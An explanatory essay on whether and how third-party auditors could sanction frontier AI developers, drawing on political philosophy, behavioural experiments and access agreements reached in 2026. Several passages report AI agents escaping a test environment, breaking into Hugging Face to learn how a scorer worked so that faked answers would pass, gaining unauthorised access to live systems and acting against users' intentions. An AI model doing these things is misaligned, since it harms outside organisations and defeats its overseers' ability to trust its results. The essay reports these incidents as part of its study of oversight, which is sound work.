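# Third-Party AI Auditors and the Authority to Sanction Developers

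## What AI auditors do and what it means to sanction a developer

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body gets access to some of an AI company's models, records or staff, compares what it finds with a standard or with the company's own promises, and reports the result. The idea comes from older trades, mainly financial auditing, in which an accounting firm examines a company's books and signs an opinion that investors rely on. AI auditing is young, and companies mostly take part voluntarily. An auditor's authority to punish a company that fails an audit is separate from its ability to audit well, and in late 2026 few outside bodies could do more to an AI company than criticise it.

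### Developers, evaluators and auditors

A developer is a company that trains AI models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that performs no more than a year behind the best of its time. Its definition of a frontier developer also includes a company that significantly extends an existing frontier model's abilities, for instance by training it further. A bank that only puts a bought-in chatbot on its website is not a developer, because it does not control what the underlying model can do.

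An evaluator mainly tests models. For example, OpenAI arranged for outside groups to test how well GPT-5, a 2025 model, could work alone for long stretches, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. An auditor has the wider job of checking a developer's models, practices or claims against a standard. Some of this work is fact-checking, which Brundage and colleagues call "verification", such as checking whether a training run used as much computing power as the company stated. Some of it concerns the organisation more than the software, such as who approves a release and how the company handles warnings from junior staff.

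The same auditor often both assesses AI systems and reviews developers' written arguments about risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began a pilot exercise in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models so that METR could assess the risk of AI agents inside these companies acting against their developers' intentions (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. It published two versions of this review, the later one covering changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

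How much an audit can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

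A certificate is a signed statement that a model or company met a particular standard at a particular time. Several American proposals would build a system around certificates and independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology found that IVOs compete with quite different designs, including a single testing body for the whole industry, a government office that approves systems before release, and outside assessors who work within the companies.

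### Four powers

An auditor may have the power to inspect, to judge, to refer a case to someone else, or to impose a sanction itself. The consequences of a finding depend largely on which of these powers the auditor holds.

Suppose a developer has published a rule for when its newest model works inside the company as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. Monitoring software must check the model's logs and raise an alarm at anything odd, and an employee must review every alarm within a day. An auditor samples 500 alarms from October and finds that 140 went unreviewed for more than a week.

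If the auditor may only inspect, it reports the count to the developer. The developer might hire more reviewers, or it might change the rule from one day to ten, and no customer would hear about the 140 alarms.

An auditor with the power to judge compares the count with the rule and concludes that the developer broke it. If the auditor may publish that conclusion, an insurer can charge the developer more and a customer can switch to a competitor, though neither has to. The judgment is easy here because the rule contains a number. If the developer had promised "adequate monitoring" instead, the auditor would have to decide what counts as adequate, and many properties of a model have no good measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what the assessors want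 to know.

An auditor with the power to refer sends the file to an office that can act on it, such as a regulator or a state attorney general. That office opens its own case, hears the developer's side, and some months later fines the company or drops the matter. The 140 alarms are now evidence in somebody else's proceeding. (Bills such as the FRONTIER Act would tie a finding of this kind more closely to a government order.)

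If the auditor can impose a sanction itself, it tells the developer the same evening to take the model off agent work until staff have cleared the backlog. The developer then either complies or breaks the contract or law that gave the auditor that power.

A body can hold one of these powers without the others. A court imposes penalties without inspecting a data centre, and a complaints line may refer cases that its staff have not judged. Nearly every auditor has a modest power to impose a sanction, because it can refuse to sign off.

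### Sanctions from mild to severe

A sanction is a cost that somebody imposes on a developer for a breach. The usual ones, in rough order of severity, are these:

| Sanction | What the auditor or authority does | Where the cost comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse publication | Publishes the finding | Customers, staff and investors, if they react |
| Qualified opinion | Signs the report but names what it cannot vouch for | Insurers and buyers who read the exception |
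| Refused or withdrawn certificate | Declines to certify, or cancels an earlier certificate | Anyone who insists on a certificate before dealing with the developer |
| Referral | Sends the case to a body with stronger powers | Legal expense, an investigation, and the chance of something worse |
| Fine | Takes money, under a law or a penalty clause in a contract | The developer's accounts |
| Suspension of a model | Orders the developer to stop training, releasing or running it | Lost revenue and lost ground to rivals |

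A "qualified opinion", a term from accounting, is an approval with a stated reservation. In the invented case, the auditor might approve the developer's monitoring in general but add that it could not confirm that alarms were reviewed on time in October.

This order is only rough. Withdrawing a certificate has little effect if nobody asks to see one, but it can shut a developer out of a whole market if the law requires one for every sale. Fines are also hard to place because the companies are so large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A $10 million fine would be about one fifty-thousandth of that sum, so a developer might well choose to pay it rather than delay a release by a week.

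Mild sanctions also carry more force when severe ones can follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their model. A bank supervisor starts with a question, then issues a warning, then an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. It rarely goes that far, but a bank that knew no order would follow could ignore the warning. An AI developer criticised by an evaluator today is in roughly that position.

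### Ability, standing and legitimacy

Many people and organizations have the practical ability to harm an AI company without necessarily having the authority to punish it for a safety breach. For example, a cloud provider could shut off the computers it rents to the company, and a newspaper could spoil the company's share sale by publishing a leaked memo.

For auditors, standing is the recognised right of a particular body to sanction a particular party. A football referee can send off a player in the match she has been appointed to, but not a player on the next pitch. Similarly, an auditor whose contract with one developer lets it suspend a model has no standing over that developer's competitors.

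Lawyers use "standing" differently, to mean the right to bring a lawsuit, which in US federal courts depends on having suffered a concrete injury. A family harmed by a chatbot may have standing to sue the company that made it, but has no right to inspect that company or halt the model. An auditor might have both of those rights and still be unable to sue anyone.

Legitimacy is harder to define because people use the word in two senses. A body has normative legitimacy if its right to sanction is justified, and social legitimacy if people widely believe that it is. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, was widely seen as legitimate until Enron collapsed. Enron was also paying it millions, which is a good reason to doubt that it deserved the trust. An auditor might also have normative legitimacy but lack the social kind, for example if a fair public process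 appoints a competent auditor but half the country believes that industry controls it.

A body can have standing without legitimacy in either sense. For example, a developer could sign a contract that lets an auditor owned by its main rival suspend its models. The auditor would have standing, but hardly anyone would accept its decisions as fair. Standing also doesn't guarantee that a body will act. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad legal powers over Credit Suisse and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, used many of them over several years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

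### The events of summer and September 2026

Without an accident at OpenAI, these distinctions might have interested only specialists. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which their creators suspected were impossible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July.

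OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff who were running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May without understanding what it meant.

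OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse what had happened, and gave them roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Their 91-page analysis corrected the common account of the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The outside review was useful, but OpenAI had limited it to the week from 7 to 13 July, so the public had to rely largely on the company's own account of the weeks before and after. The two groups could inspect what happened that week and publish their judgment, but they had no further role.

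The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked for independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases, with access to the models involved and their training data. This was still only a request for stronger powers of inspection. Anthropic meanwhile searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

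The other push came from inside the companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. On 7 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

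These opinions don't show that an outside auditor would judge better than the people it was checking, but they are relevant to who should be able to order a halt. Both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, but they made those decisions themselves, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. If Marks is right about the pressure, a developer that alone decides when to stop will tend to stop too late.

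Within a week of the resignation, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This access gives evaluators more power to inspect. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that such evaluators can "look and warn, but not stop", and found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

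## What gives anyone the right to sanction, and what makes people accept it

An outside auditor's right to stop or punish a developer could rest on the developer's consent, delegation from a lawful government, the auditor's superior expertise, a fair procedure, or acceptance by the people whom AI development endangers. Each ground supports part of the auditor's authority, but seemingly not all of it.

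### Locke on the right to punish

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagined a "state of nature" in which people share no government but still have a duty not to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke thought this duty would be useless if nobody could enforce it. Since no one in this state ranks above anyone else, if one person may enforce the duty, everyone may. So anyone may punish a wrongdoer, but the punishment must be proportionate and may serve only to repair the harm and prevent more of it.

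Locke distinguished the right to punish from the right to compensation. Everyone may punish, because everyone has an interest in deterring further offences, but only the injured party can claim damages or waive them. On this view, only Hugging Face could demand compensation from OpenAI for the break-in of July 2026, but METR or a stranger would have as much right as Hugging Face to punish OpenAI.

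Locke expected readers to find this strange, so he asked them what right a country has to punish foreigners. A visitor who commits a crime in England had no say in English law and never agreed to it. If an English magistrate may still punish him, the right to punish cannot come only from the offender's consent. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that objects that it never agreed to be sanctioned.

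If everyone had the right to punish, people would judge their own cases. They would go easy on themselves and their friends, and anger would make them too harsh with everyone else. Locke's remedy in the *Second Treatise* was government. He argued that people in the state of nature lack a settled law, an impartial judge and enough power to carry out a sentence, so they hand their power to punish to the community, which applies the same standing rules to everyone.

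A developer that investigates its own accident, as OpenAI did after the break-in, is judging its own case. An auditor could be the impartial judge. But in Locke's argument, people give the power to punish to a whole political community, not to a firm hired by the party being judged. His argument therefore strongly supports taking the decision away from the developer, but only weakly supports giving it to any particular auditor.

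### Consent

A developer can accept punishment in advance by signing a contract that lets the auditor suspend a model after certain findings. It then has little ground to object when the auditor does so. A contract also settles details that Locke's universal right to punish leaves open, such as which models the auditor may suspend and for how long.

A reckless developer can refuse to sign a contract with an auditor. One that does sign may pick a lenient auditor, or cancel the contract once the findings become expensive. A developer can also give up only its own rights. If criminals might use its model to attack a hospital, the developer cannot agree on the hospital's behalf that a lenient auditor is good enough.

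Defenders of consent can answer part of this objection by pointing out that a contract may run for years and make cancellation costly, and that insurers or large customers may refuse to deal with a developer that has not signed one. But the harder it is to refuse, the less the signature proves. David Hume made a similar objection in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) to theories like Locke's, which held that a citizen consents to the government by staying in the country. Hume compared this citizen to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A start-up that cannot get insurance without an auditor's signature is in a similar but milder position. Its consent still counts for something, but much of the justification for sanctioning it has to come from the insurers' reasons for requiring that signature.

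### Delegation from a government

A legislature can pass laws that bind all developers, careful or reckless, without their consent. It can also appoint an auditor to apply those laws, much as Locke's community appoints a judge. Brundage and colleagues would use this authority indirectly. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could strip a bad auditor of its accreditation and would draw its legitimacy from the government's final approval of its standards.

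However, handing this power to auditors makes it less accountable, because voters can remove a legislator but not the partners of an auditing firm. The government may also have its own reasons to favour or punish a developer, for example if its army depends on that developer's models. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described how officials at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. If an auditor's licence depended on such a centre, a developer that had quarrelled with the president could reasonably doubt it would get a fair hearing.

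Locke wrote that absolute monarchs "are but men", and that people are worse off under a ruler who judges his own case, with nobody free to question him, than they were without a government. When a government delegates power to an auditor, the usual protection against this is to limit that power. The legislature writes the standard, the auditor publishes its reasons, and a court can overturn the result. With those limits, delegation seems the best basis for severe sanctions, such as suspending a model, because it covers developers that would never sign a contract and lets them appeal.

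### Expertise and Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, justified authority by what it does for the people under it. On the "service conception" he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its instructions than by using their own judgment. The instructions have to reflect those reasons, not the authority's convenience, and the people who receive them should let them replace their own judgment of what to do. Raz gives the example of two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator. If they then go on acting on their own views of who was right, they have misunderstood what an arbitrator is for.

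A developer already has a strong reason not to release a model that would help criminals shut down a hospital. Suppose the developer's managers would approve five of every hundred dangerous models, an auditor would approve one, and both would block harmless models equally often. On Raz's account, the managers should follow the auditor even when they feel sure it is wrong, because they would feel just as sure when they were the ones who were wrong.

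An auditor may know less about AI than the developer and still judge better, just as a sober driver of average skill is safer than a drunk racing driver. If commercial pressure keeps developers going, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in September, an auditor's main advantage may be that it is not under that pressure.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund called the inference from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but she cannot fine him for eating something else. Raz's defenders can reply that a diet is mostly the patient's own affair. Raz later added that authority holds only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself, and the release of a dangerous model is surely such a case. Even so, showing that the developer ought to obey does not show that the auditor may punish it for disobeying,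 so expertise supports an auditor's power to judge more strongly than its power to sanction.

The auditor also needs real expertise. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many open questions about the science of third-party evaluation and the evaluators' independence. If a test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, the developer gains nothing by deferring to it, whatever the auditor's credentials. On Raz's account, an auditor can have authority in one area but not another, so the same auditor might still deserve deference on computer security, where the methods are older.

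### Fair procedure

People who disagree about the right result can often agree on a fair way to reach one. A developer and its critics may never settle what counts as adequate monitoring, but both might accept a ruling from someone who applied a published standard, heard both sides and gave reasons. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) draws on psychological findings that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority explains itself and treats them neutrally.

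Good procedure alone does not give anyone the right to sanction. If a woman puts her neighbour on trial over his hedge, hears his defence and explains her ruling, he still does not owe her the fine. Abiri makes this point about the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions on what users may post. The board's reasoned opinions can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta's power over public speech. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises make the rules for AI, in terms ordinary people can follow, with an impartial review for anyone who objects.

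A contract or a law gives a new auditor standing to sanction, and the auditor can forfeit it by acting unfairly. Fair procedure therefore works better as a condition on the auditor's right than as its source. Someone who puts more faith in procedure could reply that many respected courts have murky origins and gained acceptance by deciding cases fairly for a long time. This may well be true, but it mostly explains how a body gains social legitimacy.

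### Acceptance by the people at risk

Many of the people a model endangers are not its customers. Patients in a hospital that criminals attack using AI, for example, have no contract with the developer, and their country may have no law on the matter. They should arguably have some say in who monitors the developer, just as people living below a dam should have some say in who inspects it.

It is less clear who should have a say in whether auditors may sanction developers. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, argued in 2007 that if everyone whom a decision might affect deserves a say in it, then nearly everyone in the world deserves a say in nearly everything. This conclusion is hard to avoid with frontier AI. Popular support also does not make a verdict correct, since a frightened majority might support suspending a harmless model.

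Both problems are smaller if the public has to accept only the overall arrangement rather than each verdict. A legislature, or a panel of randomly chosen citizens, could represent the people at risk in deciding who audits and by what rules. The auditor would then decide individual cases on the evidence. This arrangement is close to delegation, and it probably adds most where the danger crosses borders, since people abroad have no vote in the country that regulates the developer.

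### Who is in a position to blame

Philosophers also ask when a person has standing to blame, a narrower matter than the standing to sanction. A wrongdoer may deserve criticism that a particular critic lacks the standing to give. On the usual view, the critic must not be a hypocrite or complicit in the wrong, and the wrong must in some way concern the critic. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) distinguished the retort that the critic has done the same thing from the retort that the critic helped to bring it about. R. Jay Wallace (2010) explained the fault in hypocrisy as a kind of inequality, since the hypocrite holds other people to a standard from which he excuses himself.

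Macalester Bell (2013) rejected these conditions, arguing that a hypocrite's blame can still be accurate and can still make the wrongdoer change. She seems to be right about an auditor that only counts things, because a count of unreviewed alarms is the same whoever reports it. But if the auditor has to decide whether monitoring was "adequate", readers must trust its judgment, so they have good reason to ask about its own conduct.

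An auditor that the developer pays can meet all three conditions. Payment does not make it a hypocrite, and the contract makes the developer's conduct its business. It becomes complicit if it approved a practice last year that it condemns this year, or if it softened a report to keep the client. The more serious worry, which Locke raised about friends, is that payment gives the auditor a reason to blame too little. That can do great harm even when the auditor has standing to blame.

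An auditor that borrows its staff from a rival developer has a weaker claim to sanction. Suppose Anthropic engineers judged OpenAI for letting its agents escape from a test. Anthropic had found similar incidents of its own, so OpenAI could fairly tell the engineers to look at their own company first. It could add that competition from Anthropic was part of the pressure that led to hurried testing. The engineers do have some legitimate interest in the matter, because one company's accident endangers everybody, but their employer would also profit if a sanction delayed OpenAI.

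People who used to work for a rival are a harder case. An engineer is not responsible for everything her old employer did, and she may be one of the few people who know where to look. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. This seems better than excluding them, which would deprive auditors of much of the expertise that their authority partly depends on.

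### How private regulators win acceptance

A body can have a good claim to authority that hardly anyone accepts. The sociologist Mark Suchman sorted the reasons for acceptance in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). He defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within some system of norms and beliefs. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy with people whose interests it serves, moral legitimacy with people who think it does the right thing in the right way, and cognitive legitimacy with people who find it easy to understand or take it so much for granted that they can hardly imagine doing without it.

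An insurer might accept an AI auditor for pragmatic reasons, because the auditor's reports help it set prices. A citizen might accept the same auditor on moral grounds after learning that it takes no money from developers. Few people take AI auditors for granted as they do lift inspectors. In Suchman's account, being taken for granted is the hardest kind of acceptance to obtain and the most durable. A new auditor will mostly have to rely on pragmatic acceptance, which may disappear with the first finding that costs somebody money.

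In a 2008 article on legitimacy and accountability, the regulation scholar Julia Black argued that regulators without state backing depend on acceptance by several audiences at once. Some people care whether the regulator follows the law and proper procedure. Others care about justice, democratic control, or whether the regulator does its job well. These demands can conflict, so a regulator may lose one audience's acceptance by doing what another wants.

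Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, described attacks in September 2026 on some AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and that has long treated AI as a major danger. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, found that few people trust either the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. The experience that makes an evaluator credible to a developer's engineers can therefore count against it in Washington. An auditor could hire people from other trades, such as bank examiners, but it would then have to convince the engineers that these hires understand the technology.

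### Whom the public wants to test AI

Polls give a rough idea of what Americans would accept. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 per cent of US adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 per cent wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent the company itself (people could choose more than one). When asked who should write the rules, 54 per cent chose the government, 53 per cent chose companies working together, and only 16 per cent would let each company write its own.

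*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults that the polling company Verasight ran on 18 and 19 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Of those surveyed, 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system that poses a risk. When asked who should generally have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 16 per cent chose the company, and 35 per cent were not sure.

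Together, the two surveys suggest that Americans want outside experts to test models and the government to do any blocking. Neither shows support for letting a private auditor halt a model on its own.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) had broadly similar results. Asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and so has a stake in such answers, but Gallup and Verasight found much the same distrust of companies that act alone.

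These preferences are probably not very firm. Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, the US government or Anthropic itself. 56 per cent said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic.

### Experiments on choosing who punishes

Laboratory games show whether people obey an authority, rather than just what they say about it in surveys. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a community with punishment and one without. Every player received 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that community's members. A selfish player therefore did best by keeping everything and sharing in what the others gave. In the community with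 sanctions, players could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

In an experiment where players chose between a community with sanctions and one without, 93 per cent had chosen the one with sanctions by the last round. Its members contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, against 3.2 in the other community. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities and fully reproduced the result in five. In Oxford, only 64 per cent ended up in the community with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn clearly more than the others.

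From the second round on, players could see what each community had earned so far, so many may have accepted punishment simply because it was profitable. The people who chose sanctions may also have been more cooperative to begin with, in which case their choice did not cause their good behaviour.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the effect of a fine from the effect of how it was imposed. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After ten rounds, the groups voted on a fine that cut the reward for cheating a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48, just below the 50 points earned by cooperating with one. A computer then randomly either applied the result of the vote or ignored it and chose for the group, and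 it told the players which had happened. The experimenters could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and who differed only in whether a vote or the computer had imposed it.

Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round when the vote had imposed it, compared with 58 per cent when the computer had. Students who had voted against it at first cooperated at about the same rate either way (41 and 42 per cent). In some later rounds they also cooperated more when the group had chosen the fine, partly because their partners were more cooperative, but this effect faded. For AI auditing, the result suggests that giving developers a say in the rules mostly improves the conduct of those that already wanted rules.

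Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested something closer to an auditor, a single monitor with the power to punish. Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, gives the details. The experiment involved 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 farmer associations, in groups of about ten. In each of six rounds a farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly divided them between herself and a common account. The experimenters doubled the common account and shared it equally. A farmer who put in *x* coins, in a group of *n* that put in *X* coins altogether, ended the round with

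(10 − *x*) + 2*X*/*n* − 3*P*

coins, where *P* was 1 if the monitor had punished her and 0 if not. With ten contributors, each coin that she gave brought her back only a fifth of a coin.

Some groups had no monitor. In others, one farmer became the monitor after two rounds, chosen by lottery or secret ballot. The monitor could pay one coin to take three from anyone who had given too little. She received no share of the common account and never faced re-election, so her only stake in whether to punish was the coin it cost her.

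Farmers under a randomly chosen monitor contributed 15 per cent more than farmers without one, and farmers under an elected monitor contributed 25.4 per cent more. So more than half of the gain under an elected monitor came from having a monitor at all. But electing the monitor also raised contributions, even before any monitor had punished anybody. In the first round with a monitor, farmers who had elected her gave 8.8 per cent more than those whose monitor was randomly chosen. Farmers punished by an elected monitor also raised their next contribution by almost a whole coin, compared with about 0.57 coins for those punished by a randomly chosen one.

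The Ugandan monitors had no personal stake in the sanctions, and this may matter as much as the ballot. The review article *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, and not if they benefited from the punishment itself. An auditor that collected a share of every fine would likewise benefit from punishing.

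Groups can also create their own authority. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish to one another. Cooperation failed when everyone punished separately, but groups sustained it when cooperative players who did not want to punish gave their power to others who would punish for the good of the group. This is fairly close to the bargain Locke described.

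Groups that vote on their own rules need enough cooperative players to reach high cooperation, however. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people by their behaviour in an earlier game and grouped the uncooperative ones together. These groups mostly followed the rules and contributed a great deal when the experimenters imposed high punishments that the players could not change, but they failed to reach high cooperation when they could vote on the rules. All these experiments tested individuals playing for small sums, and companies with shareholders and rivals may behave differently. But if the least careful developers behave like the uncooperative players, they are unlikely to vote for an auditor that can stop them.

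## Authority that developers give by pledge or contract

A developer can give an auditor authority over it without waiting for a law. It can make a public pledge, sign an access agreement, sign a contract that lets the auditor order a stop, give an outsider power in its charter, or join an industry body that disciplines its members. These options are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a badly drafted charter can protect the public less than a good contract.

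| Commitment | Powers it can give an outsider | Who can end it | What a court would probably enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | None until the developer acts on it | The developer, at any time | Little, unless the pledge deceived someone |
| Access agreement | To inspect, to judge within limits, sometimes to refer | The developer, at the latest by not renewing | Compensation, which may be tiny |
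| Contract with a stop | To inspect, judge and sanction | Either side, on the terms they agreed | An order to obey the stop, but rarely a fine |
| Trust or special share | To sanction, by a vote or a veto | Whoever can amend the charter | The vote or veto itself |
| Joint industry body | All four, if the members agree | The members together, or one member by leaving | Discipline that follows the body's own rules |

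### Public pledges

Courts in the United States and England generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and a developer gets nothing in return for a pledge in a blog post. American courts make some exceptions for people who reasonably relied on a promise and suffered a loss as a result. An evaluator that hired ten people because a developer had promised it access might recover some of what it paid them, but it would be unlikely to get the access. Regulators and investors can also pursue a company that misled them, but they would usually have to show that the statement was misleading when the company made it. A sincere promise that the company later dropped may not qualify.

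A pledge binds a developer more firmly when a law refers to it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, also serves as the safety framework that a California statute requires. The state therefore has an interest in whether OpenAI follows the framework, although OpenAI wrote it and can revise it.

The best-known pledges of 2026 came from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Nolan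 (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, but neither promise included the power to stop a release.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. This is correct, but revoking that authority can still be awkward. If Anthropic ended METR's access a month after a critical report, journalists would certainly ask why. That pressure works only while people are paying attention, and it is probably weaker when a developer quietly narrows an evaluator's access than when it ends that access entirely.

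### Access agreements

An access agreement turns the pledge into terms that both sides sign. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers usually negotiated these terms separately with each evaluator and rarely made them public. The agreements of autumn 2026 are more open, so readers can compare them with what developers pledged.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems closer to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can make METR remove confidential information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

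METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used this right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

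On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly contradicted the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR therefore has real power to judge, but readers have to take some of its reasoning on trust, and it could not order Anthropic to do anything about the threshold.

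OpenAI's agreements are narrower. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything more. OpenAI may also request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control of its report, but it states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

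Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

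In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some safety researchers said that this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that Apollo itself thought OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much to support a firm finding.

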